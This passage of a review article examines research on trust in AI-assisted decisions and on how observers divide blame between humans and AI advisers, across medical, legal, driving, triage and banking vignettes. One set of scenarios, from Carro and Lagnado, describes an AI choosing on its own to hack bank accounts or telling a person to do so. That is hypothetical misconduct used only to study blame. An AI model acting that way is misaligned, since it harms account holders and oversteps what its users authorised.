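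As at the eye clinic, acceptance was only loosely related to trust. Participants rejected between 35% and 39% of the applicant shortlists and between 22% and 30% of the bonus shortlists, with no significant difference between advisers. The content of the list mattered more than the adviser. The published percentages imply that participants rejected 45% of mostly male lists and 31% of balanced ones in the first experiment, and 38% and 12% in the second. The paper reports the effect of gender balance on rejection as non-significant, but its regression tests this effect only for the human adviser. A manager can judge a shortlist on its merits, whereas a patient usually has little to go on except how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

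This difference in position may be one reason why the doctor lost trust by using AI and the human resources employee did not. The design may be another, because Kares and colleagues showed each participant only one adviser. The earlier medical vignette studies that Schaffernak and colleagues review are also inconsistent. Some found doctors with AI as acceptable or trustworthy as doctors without it, and others found that disclosing the AI made doctors seem less competent or less empathetic. If the type and timing of support matter as much as the eye-clinic experiments suggest, studies that describe "a doctor with AI" in different ways should get different results. In both the doctor and the human resources comparisons, the AI alone ranked last.

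### Objective tasks and risky ones

The task matters too. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) surveyed 923 Swiss adults on how each of 17 tasks should be divided between humans and AI, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). Respondents also rated how objective each task was and how risky an error would be.

| Task | Preferred share for AI | Perceived objectivity | Perceived risk |
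|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 59 | 40 |
| Grading a maths exam | 49 | 69 | 42 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 |
| Writing a novel | 29 | 34 | 28 |
| Selecting a job candidate | 26 | 52 | 53 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 |

Respondents preferred a larger share for AI in tasks they considered objective and a smaller one where errors seemed risky. The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction for objectivity, apparently by mistake. Ratings of objectivity and risk together explained half of the variation between tasks. At equal risk, each extra point of objectivity was associated with about one extra point for AI.

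Medical diagnosis shows why both ratings are necessary. Respondents thought it almost as objective as grading a maths exam, but they perceived far more risk and wanted AI to do much less of it. In comments from the eye-clinic experiments, participants gave a different reason, that an AI cannot take in the whole patient. Both reasons may be true, but the survey gives little support to the idea that people keep AI away from diagnosis because they see diagnosis as a matter of personal judgement.

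Michel and Siegrist did not assign objectivity or risk at random, and their tasks also differed in many other ways. The more objective tasks tended to be riskier, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Seventeen tasks are a better basis than the two that Ashoori and Weisz compared, a meal plan and a prison sentence, but they are still few. The preferred share of 33 for AI in diagnosis does not show what role respondents wanted AI to have. The AI might highlight features in an image or propose a diagnosis for the doctor to check. Few respondents wanted to exclude AI entirely, 13% for a diagnosis and 24% for a court judgment.

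### How clinicians judge AI-supported decisions

Professionals have their own reasons to trust or distrust AI-supported decisions, since they are responsible for the result. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, first surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. Both groups expected AI to improve practical areas such as diagnosis and follow-up care (average 3.96 out of 5). Respondents also rated whether AI threatened their professional identity, for example by making medical expertise less distinctive or weakening confidence in their own skills. Students felt this threat more than clinicians did (d = 0.69). People who expected more benefits did not feel significantly less threatened, so a doctor may welcome AI and still worry about what work it will leave for doctors.

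A separate group of 68 clinicians then judged one of three vignettes. In the first, an AI in intensive care recommended a treatment that departed from the guidelines. In the second, clinicians and an AI disagreed during emergency triage, with little time to decide. In the third, an AI proposed an individual cancer treatment outside the guidelines, and the doctor and patient had to discuss it. The clinicians rated statements about trustworthiness, explainability and responsibility from 1 to 5.

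Average ratings were 3.22 for trustworthiness, 4.32 for explainability and 4.33 for responsibility. When asked to weigh these concerns against one another, clinicians tended to agree that they would not follow advice they did not understand (3.57 to 4.00, depending on the vignette) and to disagree that trust could replace an explanation (2.42 to 2.65). Explainability ratings were lower in the triage case (3.92) than in the other two. Time pressure may be the reason, but the case also differed in other ways.

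These numbers are weak evidence. Moldt and colleagues assigned the vignettes by day of birth, which is close to random assignment but not equivalent to it. Cronbach's alpha was .48 for trustworthiness and .35 for responsibility, so the items on each scale barely measured the same thing. With about 23 clinicians per vignette, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so we can conclude little from the similar trust ratings in all three cases. The results describe what clinicians demand of AI advice, but without a version that left out AI, they cannot show whether the advice made clinicians trust a decision less.

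### Who should answer for the decision

Trust in a public decision may also depend on what happens if the decision is wrong. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented 978 people in China with a scenario in which an AI system calculates their welfare subsidy and an official confirms the amount. The researchers varied who would have to answer for the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operate it) and who would hold them to account (political leaders, experts or citizens). Combining these gave nine versions, and each participant read three.

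Participants rated their trust in the decision, their acceptance of it and its fairness, which Wang and colleagues treated as three aspects of legitimacy. All three ratings were highest when officials were accountable for the decision and lowest when the AI system was. Ratings were also higher when citizens were the overseers and lowest when experts were, although the researchers had expected people to prefer experts. They suspect that Chinese participants regard experts as close to the government, in which case the result might not hold outside China.

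All of these effects were small. Trust was 0.30 points higher on a seven-point scale when officials were accountable than when developers were (d = 0.15), and 0.18 points higher with citizens as overseers than with experts (d = 0.13). The effects may have been small because nothing went wrong in the scenario. Wang and colleagues expect stronger preferences after a harmful error, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also excluded 694 of 1,672 recruits, most of them for failing to identify who was accountable to whom. Many people who receive an official letter about their subsidy would probably miss this detail too.

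Participants in the scenario study judge who should answer for the decision. This differs from judging who deserves blame for a particular mistake, because an observer might want the official to explain an error and still think the developer caused it.

### When the AI corrects the professional

In all these scenarios, participants knew little or nothing about how well the professional had performed. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), some participants saw the professional make a mistake. In this online simulation, 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some, the adviser at first failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the error by checking a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic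 warning from the AI. The other participants went through the same three arrangements without an error. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants trusted the adviser less after the mistake, even though it had no lasting consequence. Without AI, trust in the adviser averaged 85 out of 100 when there was no error and 64 when there was one. Participants also rated the adviser as less expert, less honest and less well-meaning after an error. Their views of the AI did not change significantly. Those who had watched it catch the adviser's error trusted it no more than those who had seen it with nothing to correct. Ratings of the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three items.

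AI support may have reduced the effect of an error on willingness to use the adviser again. On a scale from 1 to 7, this willingness was 1.97 points lower after an error without AI, 1.21 points lower when the adviser called on the AI, and 0.61 points lower when the AI intervened automatically. These differences between arrangements were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest ones.

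The asymmetry supports only limited conclusions because the AI was always right, while the adviser's performance varied between participants. The experiment therefore compares the trust lost after a human error with the trust gained after an AI success. It can't show whether an AI that made a mistake would lose as much trust as the adviser did, or whether people would give the AI more credit for being right if they knew it sometimes failed. Participants may have assumed that software knows the course rules, in which case they learned nothing new from a correct warning. They also didn't see the AI's reasons or how confident it was.

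Kim and colleagues conclude from the trust ratings that people continued to hold the adviser responsible, but they did not ask about responsibility. Students could trust an adviser less after such a slip without thinking the adviser deserved much blame.

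## Scenario studies of how observers divide responsibility

A student may lose trust in an adviser without deciding who was to blame for the invalid course, so researchers have to ask about responsibility directly. The answer matters most when the harm is serious. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports the company's reply that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If that is right, the reviewers were decision-makers with AI advice. An observer might hold them fully responsible for a wrongful denial, or might think that the algorithm reduces their responsibility.

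### Shared agency, mere tool and the responsibility gap

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) sets out two hypotheses about how observers divide responsibility between a human and an AI that gives advice. Under the shared-agency hypothesis, observers treat the AI as a second agent that could have acted differently, so when it gives advice they should hold it more responsible and the human less. Under the mere-tool hypothesis, observers treat the AI like a thermometer, which can't take on any of the human's responsibility. The human's responsibility should then stay the same, or even rise, because someone with better information has less of an excuse.

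Philosophers have debated the related question of who deserves the blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He reasoned that it is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour, and that nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract that reviews the debate, critics reply that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover nearly all such cases. For example, a hospital that installs an unpredictable system without safeguards is at fault for doing so. Even those who defend the idea of a responsibility gap accept that it need not arise if people keep meaningful control of the machine.

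Even when an AI only advises and a person makes the final decision, something like a responsibility gap could arise in practice if observers excuse that person for following the advice and blame a system that cannot pay damages or make amends. Experiments can measure how observers assign blame, though they cannot settle who deserves it.

### A warning system in a car

In the main study by Longin and colleagues, each participant read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as a car with priority approaches from the right. Across eight versions of the story, the driver's AI assistant was either active or inactive, it communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. The researchers recruited 880 people online and excluded 134 who failed quality checks, leaving 746. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately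 on a slider from −100 (completely disagree that the party was responsible) to 100 (completely agree).

The table shows how much the average rating changed when the assistant was active rather than inactive, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column comes from a later control study, in which the warning system contained no AI.

| Party | AI, crash | AI, crash avoided | No AI, crash |
|---|---|---|---|
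| Driver | −28 (−38 to −17) | −43 (−52 to −33) | −17 (−29 to −6) |
| Assistant or tool | +47 (38 to 58) | +137 (129 to 145) | −14 (−28 to 0) |

When the AI was active, participants held the driver less responsible and the assistant more responsible, as the shared-agency hypothesis predicts. Their ratings of blame or praise and of causality followed the same pattern. The results were the same whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, so a human-like voice cannot explain them. Yet participants described the assistant as a tool in every version, as the mere-tool hypothesis predicts, and apparently saw no contradiction in a tool sharing responsibility.

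Even with the 47-point rise after a crash, participants on average still disagreed that the active assistant was responsible, though less firmly than when it was inactive. With the assistant inactive, they rated the driver 18 points lower after a crash than after an avoided one, so the driver's average after a crash can have been at most 82. The assistant's average was 143 points below the driver's, or at most −61. Adding 47 brings it to at most −14, which is still on the "disagree" side of the scale. After an avoided crash, the active assistant's average must have been at least 37, so participants agreed that it was responsible for the good outcome.

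The active assistant thus received much more credit than blame. Its rating differed by 86 points between the two outcomes, while the driver's differed by only 3. Longin and colleagues point to earlier research in which human advisers also received more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. The participants' judgments of the assistant may also have been reasonable, since a warning probably helped if the crash was avoided but did not if the crash happened. The researchers ran the crash scenarios first and the others later with new participants, so they did not assign the outcome at random, but that probably cannot explain a difference as large as 86 points.

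### The same warning without AI

Longin and colleagues conclude that observers divide responsibility only when AI is involved. They base this on their control study, in which 194 people read the crash scenario with an ordinary warning system in place of the AI. Participants assigned the warning system no more responsibility when it was active, and if anything less.

But the driver's rating still fell by 17 points. The paper reports this drop as non-significant (p = 0.156), although its confidence interval excludes zero. The p-value comes from a statistical model designed for yes-or-no outcomes, which may explain the mismatch. Even a non-significant result would not show that this drop was smaller than the 28-point drop with AI. The researchers would need to test the difference between the two drops to show that, but they analysed each study separately.

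The published intervals allow a rough comparison. The driver's drop was 11 points larger with AI than without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −5 to 26, so chance could explain it. For the assistant, the difference was about 61 points, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The experiments give good evidence that observers assign responsibility to an AI that they do not assign to an ordinary device, but little evidence that AI advice relieves the driver of more responsibility than any other warning would. Observers may simply think better of a driver whose safety system is on.

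Both comparisons use separately recruited samples. The control study had only half as many participants in total as the main study's crash scenarios, and it left out the scenario in which the crash was avoided, where the AI's effect was largest.

### A human adviser in the AI's place

The driving experiments cannot show whether observers treat an AI differently from a human adviser, because an inactive assistant gives no advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports that comparison, with real decisions and real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some had read advice urging either the selfish or the generous choice, written by another person or by the language model GPT-4. Then 633 American observers learned what the advice had recommended,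 who or what had written it, and what the decision-maker chose. They could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent. The researchers drew a tenth of the observers at random and carried out one of their punishments.

| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment, human adviser | Points spent on punishment, AI adviser |
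|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without advice, observers spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice. Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and generous advice increased it. This fits attribution theory, because bad advice provides an external cause for a selfish choice, while someone who ignores good advice is the only one to blame. Punishment was almost the same whether the adviser was a person or an AI. After selfish advice, the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point in either direction.

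Observers also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a single scale, with one fully responsible at each end. They assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, so decision-makers who followed an AI seemed more responsible but were not punished more. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, found a similar split in two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same task, but assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future conduct.

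The punishment experiment is stronger evidence than a rating, because punishing cost the observers money. But the decision-makers in it knowingly made selfish choices, whereas a radiologist who follows a wrong reading makes a mistake, believing the reading is right.

### Three levels of AI involvement in a legal decision

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) examines how people assign responsibility for an honest error. Liu and Li recruited 300 adults aged 18 to 35, none of them legal experts, and assigned 100 to each of three vignettes. In every vignette, a legal recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information, and the outcome was inappropriate. Participants gave the human reviewer and the AI separate responsibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

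| AI involvement | What the AI does | What the reviewer does | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Finds and organises documents | Assesses the evidence and makes the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Moderate | Drafts a recommendation with reasons | Can inspect the evidence and revise or reject the draft | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| High | Does most of the analysis | Mainly checks for obvious procedural errors and confirms | 3.87 | 4.76 |

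These differences are large. The reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points between low and high involvement, a Cohen's d of about 1.9. With high involvement, participants rated the AI as more responsible than the reviewer who confirmed its recommendation.

The vignettes changed three things at once, so they can't show whether a more capable AI by itself takes responsibility off the human. As the AI did more, the reviewer also had less authority and fewer opportunities to intervene. Participants may have excused the reviewer because the AI did the analysis, because the reviewer had little power to change the result, or because the reviewer had done less of the work. The reviewer's responsibility rating fell twice as far between low and moderate AI involvement as between moderate and high, but this larger drop can't be attributed to receiving a recommendation, because the reviewer's role changed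 at that step too. To separate the features, researchers would need a factorial vignette study that included, for example, an AI that does most of the analysis and a reviewer with full power to reject it. Liu and Li acknowledge that the features changed together and limit their conclusions to the three scenarios as wholes.

They also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Participants rated the reviewer's control over the decision and "psychological ownership" of it, meaning how far it reflected the reviewer's own judgement. Ownership fell by 0.960 points from low to moderate involvement. Among participants with the same scenario and the same rating of control, each additional point of ownership was associated with 0.401 more points of responsibility. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.385, the estimated part of the 1.12-point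 fall in responsibility that passed through ownership alone.

The calculation is correct but is weak evidence of what observers were thinking. The control questions covered whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI's work, and the vignettes had just given participants the answer. A low score may therefore show only that they had read the text. The researchers also did not assign ownership or control at random, and the two ratings were so closely correlated (0.81) that they are hard to tell apart.

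A further problem is that whichever variable the researcher puts first seems to account for about four-fifths of the 0.72 points that pass through ownership and control. Paths that begin with ownership account for 0.58 points if the model assumes that ownership affects control, and paths that begin with control account for 0.59 if it assumes the reverse. The data cannot show which order is right, because the final equation contains the same variables in both models and fits equally well.

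The study's records are also too incomplete for Liu and Li to say why 18 of 318 candidates were not retained, or exactly how the computer assigned the vignettes. These gaps probably do not account for effects this large, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the effects.

### In, on and out of the loop

Other experiments vary the human's control while keeping the AI's error the same. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two, with 260 and 520 participants. In both, an AI triage system, which sorts hospital patients by urgency, wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. A nurse operates the system, the hospital's IT staff designed it, and the hospital's board commissioned it.

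The first experiment compared three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the AI's classification takes effect only if the nurse authorises it, so the classification serves as advice. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and the nurse intervenes when necessary. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without the nurse's control. Participants rated the moral responsibility of all four parties.

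The observers' ratings of each party differed little between having the nurse in the loop, where she had to approve each decision, and on the loop, where she could only step in, although regulators and scholars attach great importance to this distinction. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the ratings of the nurse greatly (d above 1.39) and those of the IT staff and the board moderately (d above 0.73). The AI's rating was practically the same in all three arrangements.

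Observers seem to care about whether the nurse could have prevented the error. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found the same for machines that act autonomously in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. Observers blamed a person more for the AI's mistakes when they knew that person could have taken control, even if the option was only theoretical. The people who could take control may see their own responsibility differently, which Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) study in *Don't blame me*, their research on human oversight.

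The triage results also help interpret the legal scenarios, where the reviewer's responsibility fell as the AI's rose. In the triage experiment, the nurse's rating changed but the AI's did not. Perhaps observers judge an AI's responsibility mainly by what it does, and a human's by what the human could have done about it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) does not entirely fit this explanation. Its participants rated the car's blame at 76 out of 100 when it was fully autonomous, but at only 60 or 49, depending on the arrangement, when it shared control with a human.

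The second triage experiment also varied whether the system met two conditions that philosophers have proposed for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that the people involved consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can and cannot do. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system did not meet these conditions, but their ratings of the nurse and the AI did not depend on them. The effects were modest, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.3 for the IT staff and 0.4 for the board.

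### Autonomy, foreseeability and norm violation

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado examined three properties of an actor that might explain these patterns of responsibility: how freely the actor chose, whether the actor could foresee the harm, and whether the actor broke a norm. Their five studies all concern the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. In most of the scenarios, a user gives an AI a task and the AI carries it out, which is delegation rather than advice. The third study swaps the roles, so the AI gives the instruction and a person does the hacking. This comes closest to advice, because the person decides whether to act on the instruction.

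The table shows average ratings from 0 to 100 in the second and third studies.

| Scenario | Human, causality | Human, blame | AI, causality | AI, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders hacking, AI does it | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |
| AI orders hacking, human does it | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
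| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

When the AI rather than the user chose to hack, participants assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the user. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to the AI's greater autonomy. But the user who only asked for money also broke no law and had little reason to expect a crime. Participants rated the user's ability to foresee the harm at 81 when the user ordered the hacking and 42 when the AI chose it. The AI's autonomy, the user's lawbreaking and the user's ability to foresee the harm could each explain the result, and all three changed together, much as in the legal scenarios.

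The version in which the AI also chose the goal is more informative because the AI had more autonomy, while the user was still innocent and no better able to foresee the harm (41). The ratings hardly changed, so more autonomy by itself seems to add little responsibility once the AI, rather than the user, has chosen the harmful act.

The ability to foresee harm does not by itself determine who is blamed most either. The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer discovered before release that the system could identify ways to attack banks, and released it anyway. Participants thought this developer was better able to foresee the harm than the user who ordered the hacking (81 against 71), but they put more blame on the user (88 against 78), who had intended the harm rather than only tolerated the risk of it.

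*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) also links blame to norm violation. Its three studies, with 628 participants, covered cases in which a human and a machine act independently in driving, medicine or war. Participants blamed whichever one violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the hacking scenarios, by contrast, an AI that hacked on a human's orders received a blame rating of 47, while a human who hacked on an AI's orders received 87. Observers may think an AI under orders has no real choice while a human is free to refuse, a difference that would disappear when both act independently. Earlier driving studies also had mixed results on whether observers blame machines less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one that found less blame for an automated driver than for a human when both made mistakes, and another that found more.

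### When the AI gives the instruction

Comparing the two role-swapped scenarios gives a direct estimate of how far an AI's instruction excuses the person who acts on it. Carro and Lagnado assigned about 80 participants to each. In one, the AI tells a man to "generate money quickly" and he decides on his own to hack a bank. In the other, the AI tells him to hack the bank. The more specific instruction raised the AI's blame by 31 points, from 26 to 57, but lowered the man's by only 7, from 94 to 87.

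This is a small excuse for someone who did as an AI told him. The case is also extreme, because anyone who hacks a bank knows that it is wrong, whoever or whatever suggested it. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading intends no harm and may be unable to recognise the error, so observers might be considerably more lenient. Both versions included the AI, so the 7 points measure the effect of a specific instruction compared with a vague one, not the effect of having an AI adviser.

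How much people blame the user also depends on which other people are in the scenario. When the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36 if the scenario added a developer who had failed to run proper safety tests, even though the user had now also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings stayed much the same. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding a human to the chain of events changes only how observers judge the other humans. However, the comparison is between separately recruited samples, and in the triage experiments poor design did not reduce the nurse's blame. The results may differ because every triage vignette mentioned the designers, whereas only some of the hacking scenarios included the developer. Observers who hear only about a doctor and an AI may blame the doctor partly because there is no other human in the vignette to blame.

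### Is there a gap in observers' eyes?

Participants in these experiments still assigned responsibility when an AI took part. Where the human's rating fell, the AI's usually rose by more. In the crash scenario, the AI's rating rose by 47 points and the human's fell by 28. The corresponding changes were 2.77 and 1.69 in the legal scenario, and 31 and 7 in the role-swapped hacking scenario. Participants rated each party separately, so a lower rating for the human did not require a higher one for the AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that their findings run counter to the responsibility gap, because people continued to hold users and developers responsible even when the AI chose the crime.

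That conclusion is too strong, because Matthias claimed that nobody may deserve the blame, which could be true even if everyone blames somebody. In a lecture announced by Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, the philosopher Markus Kneer considers whether people's wish to see someone punished might prevent them from recognising a responsibility gap. The experiments are better evidence that observers assign part of the responsibility to the AI even though it cannot bear it, which is a practical problem.

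Killoran and Park argue that an AI cannot be morally responsible, because it lacks moral understanding and cannot make amends, but that blame directed at it is still informative. People may blame an AI because they do not understand how it works, because it left the humans involved with too little control, or because it did something they consider unacceptable. Who should answer for the harm depends on the reason, and could include the designers of an opaque system or the managers who gave its output too much authority. We cannot tell from the AI's rating of 4.76 in the legal scenario which of these reasons people had, though the description of the reviewer's role makes lack of control a likely one.

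In the triage experiments, a formal requirement for human approval made little difference to how observers assigned responsibility. UnitedHealth's defence is that human reviewers made every decision, but observers would probably care more about whether a reviewer who disagreed with the algorithm could realistically have approved the care.

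## Scenario studies in which people imagine deciding with an AI

An insurance reviewer who confirms an algorithm's wrongful denial has a personal interest in who is blamed. Researchers study how people in this position assign blame by asking participants to imagine being the decision-maker. Participants judge themselves differently from other people, even though their jobs are not at stake.

### The self-serving bias

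The self-serving bias is the tendency to explain one's successes by one's own ability or effort (in attribution theory, an internal locus of causality) and one's failures by outside causes (an external locus). An AI adviser is easy to blame because many people already distrust algorithms and few can say how a system reached its output. We might therefore expect a radiologist who missed a tumour after following an AI's wrong reading to blame the AI.

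Blaming the AI can be fair, since its reading may have caused the error. Researchers can detect a bias by comparing how people judge themselves with how they judge someone else in an identical case. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, did this in three preregistered experiments with 1,259 participants in total. In the second, 587 Americans imagined that either they or a stranger called Riley had $10 to share with an anonymous partner and first consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. Some participants read that the person then kept $8. They rated how the person should feel about this and how much praise or blame the person deserved, on scales from −50 to 50.

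When Delphi had called the selfish split ethical, participants rated themselves −11.6 on average and Riley −20.8. When Delphi had called it unethical, they rated themselves −18.2 and Riley −12.9. They therefore judged themselves more leniently than Riley only when Delphi had approved of the choice. The published analysis seems to count each participant's four ratings as if they came from four people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The 9-point difference is probably large enough to remain in a stricter analysis, but the 5-point difference in the opposite direction may not be.

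Dong and Bocian conclude that people use the AI's involvement to excuse themselves. However, their scenarios had no human adviser, so the researchers cannot tell whether an AI's approval is a better excuse than a friend's. In this experiment, they also inferred the AI's share of responsibility from whether its advice matched the choice, instead of asking participants.

Researchers can also look for the bias by comparing successes with failures. In *How Human-AI Collaboration Affects Attribution of Responsibility for Failure and Success* (2023), Passlack, Heyder and colleagues piloted a design that crosses the two outcomes with five advice conditions: no advice, human advice from an adviser of high or low expertise, and algorithmic advice of high or low accuracy. In *It was(n’t) me* (2024), Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga then used vignette experiments to study how managers attribute responsibility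 for AI-advised decisions. In *How Leaders’ Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice* (2025), the same three researchers summarise earlier work as showing a self-serving pattern, in which people who follow algorithmic advice tend to claim more responsibility for successes and shift the blame for failures.

Not all research on managers fits this pattern. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study by two of the university's researchers, Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński. In the study, managers felt more responsible when AI played a part in ethically questionable marketing decisions, and they did not try to shift the blame onto it.

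### A bank's mistake, with an AI or a human teammate

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people blame an AI more readily than they would blame a colleague. They ran four studies with 1,801 people from an online panel. Each participant read about a bank employee who assesses loan applications in a team of two. The other member was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for others. The bank later discovered a mistake, and an audit found the team responsible, but the text did not indicate which member had caused it.

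Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two team members. The employee was "you" in some versions and someone else in others. The table shows the average share participants gave the employee.

| Study | Participants | Employee | Mistake | Share with AI teammate | Share with human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | You | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
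| 2 | 602 | Someone else | Falsified client information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | (same study) | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | You | Loans that clients could not afford | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | (same study) | You | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

Participants assigned the employee more responsibility with an AI teammate in all six comparisons, with a Cohen's d between 0.24 and 0.71. (The paper's summary table gives 14.17 points for the falsified information, but 13.17 fits its other figures.) The increase did not differ significantly with the seriousness of the mistake. It was about as large for a mistake with file numbers that made another team work some overtime as for falsified records that left clients in financial hardship.

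Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this effect is strong enough to override the self-serving bias. The fourth study, which varied both the teammate and the point of view, suggests instead that the two effects add up. Participants gave themselves about 10 points less responsibility than they gave another employee, Jo, when the teammate was human, and about 8 points less when it was an AI. The bias remained, and the AI did not significantly change its size. Participants who imagined working with an AI accepted about as much responsibility (55.6) as others assigned to Jo when Jo worked with a human (55.1).

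Dong and Bocian found that people judge themselves more leniently than others when an AI is involved, but in the bank scenarios people did so just as much when the other team member was human.

Participants disagreed a good deal, which the averages do not show. In the first study, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI teammate and 24 with a human one. Since the average was near the middle of the scale, a standard deviation of 33 means that many participants must have moved the slider far towards one end. Some evidently assigned most of the responsibility for the mistake to the AI, and others assigned most of it to themselves.

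### Why the human's share rises

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people hold the AI less responsible because they see it as less autonomous. An employee can question an application or refuse to approve it, while an AI works within limits set by others. In the second study, participants used similar sliders to show which team member had more freedom to plan the work and make decisions. They gave the employee an average of 70 to 72 points when the teammate was an AI and about 53 when it was a human. A mediation analysis attributed 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points of responsibility to this difference in perceived autonomy.

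That leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. Even the 5.3 points are uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and some may have chosen a rating that justified their first answer. A better test would vary the AI's freedom directly, as Carro and Lagnado did in their hacking scenarios.

The third study tested another explanation, that working with an AI threatens people's sense of self-worth and makes them eager to admit mistakes. Participants with an AI teammate did not feel significantly more threatened. Contrary to this explanation, those who did feel threatened accepted less responsibility.

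The fourth study tested whether people excuse an AI because it seems to lack a mind. Participants attributed less mind to the AI than to a colleague, by 1.0 to 1.4 points on a 7-point scale, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation. The scale averaged the ability to tell right from wrong with three others, including memory, which has little to do with moral responsibility. Averaging could have hidden an effect of the ability to tell right from wrong.

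The way responsibility was measured may also explain part of the effect. The second study averaged three sliders, which asked whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. Punishing an AI makes little sense, so the last question may have pushed answers towards the human whatever participants thought about the mistake. The first study used one general question about responsibility and found the smallest effect, though that difference could be due to chance.

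Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister any of their four studies. This matters least for the main effect, a simple comparison that came out the same way every time. The evidence from the first study is weak (p = .036, or .058 in an analysis that accounts for the slider's direction), but the effect was clear in the other three. The explanations for the effect deserve more caution, because researchers can measure and analyse a possible cause in many ways. All four studies also concern bank loans, and participants had no stake in the outcome.

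### More AI or less, an AI or a colleague

Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human. The experiments in which AI involvement lowered the human's responsibility, such as the driving scenarios of Longin and colleagues and the legal scenarios of Liu and Li, compared a more active AI with a less active one. The two sets of results can therefore both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a loan officer makes a harmful mistake, and people divide 100 points of responsibility between the officer and the human or AI that helped.

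| Help the officer received (invented figures) | Officer's share | Helper's share |
|---|---|---|
| Software that only sorts documents | 90 | 10 |
| An AI that recommends a decision | 65 | 35 |
| A colleague who recommends a decision | 50 | 50 |

With AI advice, the officer's share of responsibility is 65 points. This is 25 points lower than with the sorting software and 15 points higher than with the colleague, so whether AI advice appears to lower or raise the officer's share depends on the comparison. An AI that recommends decisions can take on some of the responsibility, but less than a person in the same role would.

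Participants in the bank scenarios also had to divide a fixed total of blame. They may simply have found it harder to blame an AI than a colleague, without thinking any worse of an employee who worked with an AI.

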